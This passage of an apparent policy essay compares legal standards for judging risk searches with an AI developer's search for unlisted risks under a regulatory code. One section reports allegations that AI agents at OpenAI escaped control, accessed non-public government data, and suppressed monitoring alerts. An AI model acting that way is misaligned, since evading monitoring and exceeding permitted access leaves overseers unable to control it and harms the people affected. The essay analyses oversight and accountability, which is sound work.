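Under the rules, experts also need to gather only information that they can get within reasonable time and cost and can practicably review. They may take soil samples to fill a gap, but they don't have to. They can also leave out amounts of a substance too small to threaten anyone's health, much as Larkfield could give trivial candidates a single line.

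An inquiry also goes out of date. The buyer must carry it out within the year before the purchase, and must complete or update the interviews, records checks, inspections and declaration within the last 180 days of that period. Larkfield ended its search on 8 May, so on the same timetable most of it would expire by 4 November. A fixed time limit is crude for AI, because a model can change far more in six months than a piece of land does. It could still be a useful addition to the events that reopen Larkfield's search.

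A good inquiry doesn't protect a buyer who is careless afterwards. According to Quimbee's *PCS Nitrogen Incorporated v. Ashley II of Charleston, LLC*, a company called Ashley bought about 28 acres in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2003, where decades of fertiliser production had contaminated the soil. Ashley planned to clean it up and sued PCS Nitrogen to recover costs. It claimed protection as a "bona fide prospective purchaser", which is available even to buyers who know about the pollution. Taft's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense Rejected By Fourth Circuit* says such a buyer must prove all eight conditions of the defence. Wyche's *Brownfield Buyer Beware* points out that appropriate inquiry is only one of them.

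In 2013, a federal appeals court ruled against Ashley on another condition, appropriate care. Ashley had left contaminated sumps unfilled for a year longer than its own expert thought it should have, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston LLC*. Jones Day (2013), the law firm that represented PCS, reports that the court held that this duty is "at least as stringent" as the due care the law requires elsewhere.

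Ashley knew what it was buying, so this wasn't a search that found nothing. The case is still relevant to Larkfield because Ashley lost over what it did after the purchase. If complaints about dependence doubled and nobody at Larkfield reopened Candidate 7, the quality of the spring search would be a weak defense.

On another point in the same litigation, a developer was liable because it had the burden of proving that it had not moved contaminated soil while levelling part of the site, and could not do so, according to JD Supra's *Ashley II Holdings Require Caution*. A regulator could likewise place the burden of proof on AI developers. A sparse record of its search would then count against Larkfield, but would help Larkfield if the official had to prove that the search was poor.

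Lawmakers could prescribe the steps because pollution leaves traces in predictable places, such as old deeds, and because an innocent buyer has to look only for what the statute defines as hazardous substances. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency added PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, to that definition. Buyers then had to look for chemicals that earlier inquiries could leave out. A land inquiry is therefore a search for listed hazards on unfamiliar land. A similar checklist for AI would make searches easier to compare, but developers who followed it would check only the places somebody had already thought of.

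### Dangers that an automated car has not met

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, comes closer to Larkfield's problem because engineers who follow it have to deal with dangers they haven't identified. It covers accidents that can happen when nothing in the car is broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Engineers sort driving situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. They try to discover as many of the unknown hazardous ones as they can, then argue that the risk from the rest is acceptably low. The carmaker has to make that argument first to its own safety assessors and then to any authority that must approve the car.

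To gather evidence, engineers analyse how each of the car's sensors and programs could fall short, and test the car in the hazardous situations they know about. They look for others by driving long distances on ordinary roads, running randomly varied simulations, and monitoring the cars after launch. Before testing, they choose a target, such as a number of miles without dangerous behaviour, and justify it using an acceptable accident rate. They can also record how often testing reveals a new kind of hazardous situation. They could then use the Good-Turing formula to estimate the chance that the next trip will reveal another.

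Road tests alone can't show that a car is safe enough. Suppose a carmaker accepts no more than one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate on American roads. By the rule of three, it would need 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars meet that limit. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. By then the engineers would have rewritten the software many times, and it would be unclear which of the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

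Targeted tests require far fewer miles. If low sun affects 1% of driving, 3 million miles of testing in low sun provide as much exposure to it as 300 million miles of ordinary driving. But engineers can only target conditions they have identified. Finding unknown conditions still depends on ordinary driving, random variation in the simulator, and people's imagination.

Overlooked situations can be ordinary. In March 2018, before ISO had published even a preliminary version of the standard, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but it also found that Uber's system made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. A few people with no engineering training would probably have mentioned jaywalking within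 minutes if asked to list the ways people cross a road.

Larkfield could copy the form of the carmaker's argument fairly easily, by fixing an acceptable rate of harm before it tests, explaining how it looked for unknown risks, and watching what happens after release. Comparable evidence would be harder to gather. A carmaker can limit its cars to certain roads, speeds and weather, and log miles under those conditions. It also usually finds out when one of its cars hits someone. Larkfield's customers can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and lonely users might lose touch with their friends over several months without anybody reporting it. Larkfield could reduce the number of situations it has to search by restricting the product, for example by switching off memory and excluding children.

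### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European product liability is much harsher on someone who searched and missed a defect. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the producer was careless. Under the "development risks defence", the producer can avoid liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

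The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997. Under British law, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission argued that this reduced the defence to a test of reasonable care. The court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the law that way. But it held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge at the time, regardless of what is usual in the industry, and that producers are presumed to have that knowledge. The knowledge must, however, have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer could reasonably have missed.

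The defence is narrower still once people know that a danger exists. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, some of whom were infected before any test could identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because the medical profession already knew that some bags carried the infection.

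So an American agency that searches sensibly has done its duty even if it misses a document, but a European producer may still be liable for a defect that a sensible search missed. A producer that barely searched can avoid liability if nobody could have found the defect. Larkfield's ten weeks would help its defence only as evidence of how hard the defect was to discover.

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It keeps the defence, though member states can exclude it. The defence must now account for knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by updating it. If a study published in October revealed that long-term memory makes lonely users more isolated, and Larkfield was still updating the model, it could no longer rely on what scientists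 knew in May. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product is defective if the company refuses.

Candidate 7 would be hard to defend on these terms, because Larkfield's own psychologist raised the mechanism and any published research on it would count as accessible knowledge. The defence might succeed for a risk that no researcher had yet described, but Larkfield would have to prove that nothing in the accessible literature could have revealed it, and that proof would itself rest on a search that found nothing. The directive also covers only part of what the Code does. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, so nobody could use it to sue over a concentration of power.

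### Why boundaries matter

A judge can assess a search for records partly because the places where the records might be can be counted. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the Coast Guard's logbook still existed and that, if it did, it was equally likely to be at headquarters, in Miami, in New Jersey or in Georgia. Staff searched everywhere but Georgia. If they would have recognised the logbook in any place they searched, their detection rate was 75%, and finding nothing lowered the chance that it existed from 50% to 20%. Searching Georgia as well would have shown whether the logbook existed.

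Larkfield can't do this sum. It checked 14 sources and raised 25 candidates, but nobody knows whether there were 20 places to look or 2,000, so the amount it covered doesn't translate into a detection rate. The four older duties all have some kind of edge:

| Duty | What the searcher has to cover | What sets the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | An agency's own records | Its filing systems and records centres |
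| Contaminated land | One site and its surroundings | Property lines and the legal definition of a hazardous substance |
| Automated cars | Situations the car may meet | The roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive |
| EU product liability | Accessible scientific knowledge | What researchers had made available by a given date |
| The Code's search for unlisted risks | Serious harms of five broad types | Very little, because customers can use a general-purpose model for almost anything |

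The boundaries of these searches are not equally clear. Pollution can seep in from neighboring land, and a car can encounter something unusual on a quiet suburban street. But even an imprecise boundary lets an outsider identify a place inside it that the searcher ignored.

The settings and groups of users listed in Larkfield's plan could serve as a boundary for the search, which an official could check much as a judge checks record systems. The boundary would be artificial, and a serious risk could lie outside it, so searching everything on the list would support only a claim about the settings listed. The official would still have to judge whether the list was sensible, perhaps by comparing it with other developers' plans.

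### Judging a search after the harm

Officials often look closely at a search only after something has gone wrong, when the danger seems obvious. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked volunteers whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others were told that the flood had happened, and most of them called the city negligent for refusing the same precautions. The researchers' attempts to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

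California's lawsuit against OpenAI could become an early test of how a court handles this problem with AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. California wants court orders, profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has ruled on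 the claims.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what evidence the state has collected to argue that the company should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. It does not test OpenAI's search for unlisted risks, because loss of control is a listed one. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of agents escaping before the attack. Attorney General Bonta also noted that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

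The dates of this evidence matter. If OpenAI's staff knew about the Australian websites in June, they had good reason to expect more trouble in July. Of the 80 losses of control, only those that somebody noticed before the attack bear on foreseeability. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's later publications. In October, the company disclosed that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both disclosures may support an order to change how OpenAI works now, but they are weak evidence of what it could have known in July.

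OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appears to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, it is a reasonable complaint about selective enforcement, but it does little to show that the problem was unforeseeable, because if other labs had identified it before July, OpenAI could have too. Common industry practice would also not be a defence under the standard in *Commission v United Kingdom*.

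The suit may also make companies more reluctant to keep full records for fear of liability, since Bonta is using OpenAI's own warnings and incident count against it. But disclosing little is also risky. The Associated Press reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency that hides the true extent of its violations.

If Candidate 7 turned out to be real, a court would read the psychologist's objection knowing that the psychologist was right. Larkfield could show the court the file as it stood on 6 May, and it should also show the other 24 so that the court can ask whether a careful person in May would have picked that one out of the 25. A court that sees only the file on the harm that happened will tend to think that the warning stood out.

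## Field studies of when process rules become box-ticking

Governments required companies to plan for their own risks long before the Code existed, and researchers have measured some of the results. In several industries, pollution fell or food became safer after such rules took effect. Elsewhere, companies wrote plans that nobody checked and safety files that nobody read. The rules seem to work best when an outsider can measure the harm directly, which is impossible for a risk that no one has described.

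### Making companies do their own planning

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use the title term for rules that require a company to study its own operations, write a plan for controlling the hazards it finds, and usually follow the plan and keep records. Older kinds of rule tell a factory which filter to install or how much it may emit. Under one management-based rule, American meat plants have had to check each step of production since the late 1990s for points where contamination could occur. The plant sets a limit at each critical point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides what staff will do if the process breaches it.

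Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when the regulator can't easily measure the harm and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. Both conditions hold for unlisted AI risks. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, discuss such rules for sources of risk that may be "complex and unknown to the regulator". An official can't ban a harm that nobody has thought of, but can require the people who know the model best to look for one, as Measure 2.1 of the Code does.

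The approach relies on the company knowing its hazards better than the regulator does, which is also its main weakness. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards a company can most safely leave out of its plan are the ones only an insider would notice.

They illustrate the incentive with a short calculation. If planning has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves a company $1 million, the expected gain is $100,000, and the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a problem the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million, the expected result is a loss of $100,000, and the company does better by not planning. A duty to act on what it finds therefore discourages a company from looking for problems, unless the regulator can also tell when the planning was poor.

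Larkfield is in this position. Suppose its 3,100 hours of searching cost €310,000, while a sham search with the same paperwork would cost €10,000, and a real search has a 10% chance of finding a risk that costs €5 million to manage. The sham then saves Larkfield €300,000 in wages and an expected €500,000 in safeguards. If officials detect only 5% of shams, a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €750,000, less than the €800,000 saved. If they detect 20%, a fine of a little over €4 million is enough to outweigh the savings. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and the consciences of Larkfield's staff, all of which favour a real search.

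### Pollution plans and food plants

The best measurement of such a rule comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007). Fourteen American states adopted laws in the 1990s that required factories to plan how to control toxic chemicals. Bennear compared changes in releases at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such a law. Plants under the laws cut their releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds relative to comparable plants.

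The benefit appears to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have made the cheap improvements first and had little left to gain from another round of planning. If the benefits of searching for unlisted risks fade in the same way, good results in the first few years would be a poor predictor of later results.

The states in the study chose whether to adopt a law, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which covers similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

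Massachusetts required factories to write a plan for reducing chemical use but not to carry it out, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of their projects. That makes sense when the reductions also save money. An AI developer has less reason to expect savings from discovering that its product isolates lonely users. Coglianese and Nash also found weaker results among metal-finishing companies that joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998. The companies had made large improvements, but many of these happened before the programme began.

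Food safety is a closer parallel, because meat plants have to search for hazards before they can control them. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Yet after the rules took effect, the department's samples contained roughly 10% to 60% less salmonella, depending on the product, and national cases of seven major bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Other changes may have contributed, but even an incomplete hazard analysis can evidently do some good.

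The department tested meat for bacteria as well as relying on the plans. It set limits on bacteria levels, so a plant with excellent paperwork could still fail if its meat exceeded them. No such laboratory test exists for an unlisted AI risk.

Inspectors also struggled to judge whether the plans were any good. They were in the meat plants continuously, but that only let them see whether staff followed the plan. Two large offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan in their area. Fish processors got one visit a year, and on about half of those visits the line chosen for inspection wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. An AI Office with a few dozen safety staff could easily end up only reading paperwork too.

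### How compliance turns into form

*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, is an influential account of how process rules become box-ticking. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define what employers had to do. Edelman surveyed 346 organisations and traced how they responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies. An employer could adopt these visible signs of compliance with very little change in whom it hired.

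Edelman and colleagues examined more than a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 for *When Organizations Rule* (2011) and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such policies. The same could happen under the Code. "Appropriate" and "best practice" are vague, and if most developers adopt two teams and a ten-week search, officials may come to accept that as compliance, whatever the teams did.

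Some of these structures did work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring more women and Black men into management, while making particular people responsible for progress did much more. They could measure these effects because employers had reported the race and sex of their managers. A researcher comparing AI developers' searches has no similar record of the risks they missed.

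Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related process in *The Audit Society* (1997). When auditors can't easily judge the quality of some work, they check the organisation's system for controlling it. A hospital's auditor might confirm that a committee reviews patient deaths without asking whether its reviews are any good. Power adds that organisations then reshape their work to produce what auditors can check. The book mainly interprets British public services and finance and doesn't measure how often this happens. But its description fits well with the meat inspectors who could judge only whether staff followed a plan.

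### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a duct carrying very hot air. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. In 2009, the Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that it had missed the best chance to prevent the accident.

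Three organisations worked on it. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Review set out how a catastrophic hazard passed through all of them:

| Step | What the organisations did | State of the duct hazard |
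|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | BAE Systems examined the aircraft zone by zone and listed what could go wrong | On the list, as Hazard 73 |
| Assessing them | BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note that they needed further work | Open and unclassified |
| Handover, 2004 | BAE Systems gave the impression that the task was complete and did not disclose how much remained open | Still open |
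| Independent advice | QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading the reports | Still open |
| Acceptance | The ministry's team signed the work off | Still open |
| Final phase | The ministry's team rated the leftover hazards itself, on poor evidence | "Tolerable" |

In November 2004, between the handover and the end of the final phase, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod. According to the Review, this should have been a wake-up call. It could have prompted someone to re-examine Hazard 73, but the official record already listed the assessment as finished.

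According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise to document what everyone believed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry had contracted the work out and accepted it with little challenge. A developer whose last five models caused no unexpected harm could likewise assume that the sixth is safe and treat the search for unlisted risks as a formality.

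BAE Systems' search did identify the fatal hazard. The failure came afterwards, when "assessed" came to mean that a phase had ended. Larkfield's equivalent would be managers dismissing a real candidate because someone had to close the file. An auditor could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by counting the open entries. Larkfield should therefore require dated evidence before anyone changes a candidate from open to dismissed in its record.

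Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", because the old name presumes safety. The British government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, but the renaming was one of the four it rejected, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014).

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year and publish the results. They must also post a notice with the job advertisement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

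This may not be mass disobedience, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, using an exempt tool or using no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits showed results on the acceptable side of a common rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

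The Code gives developers similar discretion. Larkfield decides for itself whether a candidate risk is specific enough to advanced models to count as systemic. A report that identifies no unlisted risks is as ambiguous as an employer's missing audit.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. They concluded that the law requiring the audits had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and the companies that built the tools, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

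Officials didn't make up for these faults. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. If all of them were real, the agency's detection rate was about 6%. At that rate, an official who thought there was a 20% chance that an employer was breaking the law should still have thought there was a 19% chance after the agency cleared it.

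Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit also criticised the agency for seldom looking for violations on its own initiative, and that the agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations. New York's was the easier case, because the law at least specifies which document an employer must publish and which numbers it must contain.

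### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the existing duty most similar to the Code's search. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being, and to pay for an independent audit. The first large batch of reports and audits came out in late 2024. The Act requires platforms to assess risks "diligently" but gives little detail on what that means, so their auditors, like Larkfield's, have no clear benchmark for a good search.

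The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaigning and research organisations, reviewed the first reports in March 2025. It complained that platforms had concentrated on users' harmful posts and paid too little attention to risks from their own design, such as how they recommend content. These groups favour strict enforcement, but the European Commission has since raised similar concerns about individual companies.

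The Commission's cases became harder to prove as companies' paperwork improved. In April 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without first producing a risk assessment. TikTok suspended the programme within days.

In July 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that the risk assessment by Temu, an online marketplace, was inaccurate because it relied on general information about the industry instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. The evidence included test purchases, which showed that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys. Without those purchases, officials could only have suspected that the assessment was generic, because it looked complete.

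In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users' well-being. It said TikTok had disregarded warning signs, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. Both findings were provisional, and the companies could contest them. In each case, the Commission compared the assessment with evidence from the service itself. Officials reviewing a new AI model before release would not have comparable evidence, such as test purchases or data on night-time usage.

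### Signs that a search was only a formality

A formal exercise usually leaves some trace in the results. A pollution plan that identifies no savings looks odd, and a hazard log with 40% of its entries open looks odd to anyone who reads it. But under the Code, finding no unlisted risk is an acceptable answer, and a sham search can produce it immediately. An official has to look for signs in the record instead, each of which may also have an innocent explanation:

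| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text for different models | The company reused a template for facts that had not changed | Ask what is new about this model and where the teams looked at it |
| No dismissed candidates | Staff wrote down only the risks they took seriously | Ask each searcher separately which ideas came up |
| The search ended on the release date | Managers fixed both dates in advance | See whether the teams were still finding new candidates |
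| All dismissals date from the last few days | One meeting reviewed every candidate | Compare the length of the meeting with the number of files |
| Tasks marked complete with no result attached | The results are in another system | Open several at random |
| No changes after an incident elsewhere | The incident was irrelevant | Ask who considered it, and when |

Larkfield would pass most of these checks. But the two dismissals described earlier are dated 6 and 7 May, and the search ended on 8 May. If managers dismissed all 25 candidates in those two days, they may have read the files carefully or been clearing a list before a launch.

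A single sign is rarely enough to show that a search was a formality. Suppose 20 of every 100 searches are formalities, and a sign appears in 80% of those and 30% of genuine searches. It will then appear in 16 formalities and 24 genuine searches, so a search with the sign still has a 60% chance of being genuine, which justifies a closer look but not a fine.

Signs of box-ticking also become less useful once published, because companies can learn to avoid them. Larkfield could have an AI model rewrite last year's text, invent eight implausible risks to dismiss, and end the search a week before release. Officials should favour checks that are hard to fake, such as comparing the list of candidate risks with months of staff messages.

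### Testing the remedies

Good evidence supports unannounced checks in workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries*, found that injury rates at Californian employers the state had picked at random for inspection fell by 9.4% compared with similar employers it had not picked. A factory inspector can see a missing guard on a saw, whereas a surprise visitor to Larkfield would learn little from watching people work at their computers. The visitor could still ask for the candidate list on a random day in week four. If the list was empty then but contained 25 detailed entries dated March by the end of the search, someone at Larkfield would have to explain the discrepancy.

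The case for rotating reviewers is fairly strong too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of supplier factories. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, but also when the team had less training or experience. Few people can competently assess an AI developer, so strict rotation might bring in reviewers who are independent but inexperienced. Changing part of the team each time would probably be better.

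*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their pollution readings, a practice known as back-checking. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much the back-checks contributed. Back-checks also depend on a reading that someone can repeat. The nearest equivalent for Larkfield's auditor would be planted problems.

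Employees are often the first to know that compliance is a sham. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and credited employees with exposing 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that, without protection for whistleblowers, companies had little reason not to falsify their records. Protected reporting would help expose a search that managers cut short or a candidate risk they deleted, but not a risk that no employee noticed.

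The remaining remedy is to reward companies for reporting their own gaps. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their violations and commit to policing themselves. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) covered an early evaluation of this programme by Toffel and Short. The final version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. These facilities had volunteered, so they may have been unusually well run to begin with. Toffel and Short's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) reports that companies were more likely to keep such commitments under heavy regulatory surveillance, and less likely to if they had poor records.

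Giving companies credit for admitting gaps therefore seems to work as an addition to inspections, not a replacement for them. It would ease one of Larkfield's worries, that officials could easily fault it for admitting that none of its searchers had worked with children. The AI Office could count that admission in Larkfield's favour, provided Larkfield then found someone who had. Without that condition, companies would learn to list a few harmless gaps each year to get the credit.

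### The case for routine and for flexible rules

A routine can get a minimum of effort even from people who don't care much about the task. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so even a dull checklist that made them spend a day on each of the Code's examples might be an improvement. For example, someone at Larkfield would have to think about economic security.

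Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Ontario later pressed its hospitals to use surgical checklists, and the hospitals reported using them in nearly all operations. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after the change and found no significant fall in deaths. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had help with training. Some Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for, although deaths there were already rarer, so further gains were harder to achieve.

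Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the broader case for management-based rules on AI. They compare fixed rules to a guardrail along a road, which works only if the regulator knows where the road goes. They argue that general-purpose models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for anyone to set safe limits in advance. Management-based rules are more like a leash, which allows the model to explore but keeps a person responsible for holding it. The company would have to look for a broad range of possible harms, manage those it found and keep watching after release, and outsiders might audit the work.

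They acknowledge that companies may "go through the motions" if regulators don't supervise them. They also cite Bennear's pollution study and a fall in foodborne illness as signs that the approach can work. Both successes involved harms that could be counted, so they are weaker evidence that the approach would work for a search whose failures may go unnoticed for years. But for unlisted risks, the alternative to a process rule is usually no rule, since a regulator that could specify the harm would add it to the list.

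Coglianese and Crum also propose stricter oversight for a company with a bad record, through more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure or a requirement that the regulator approve its plans. The AI Office could start every developer with the same light review. If it then caught a developer resubmitting last year's search as the search for a new model, it could require that developer to get its next search plan approved before starting work.
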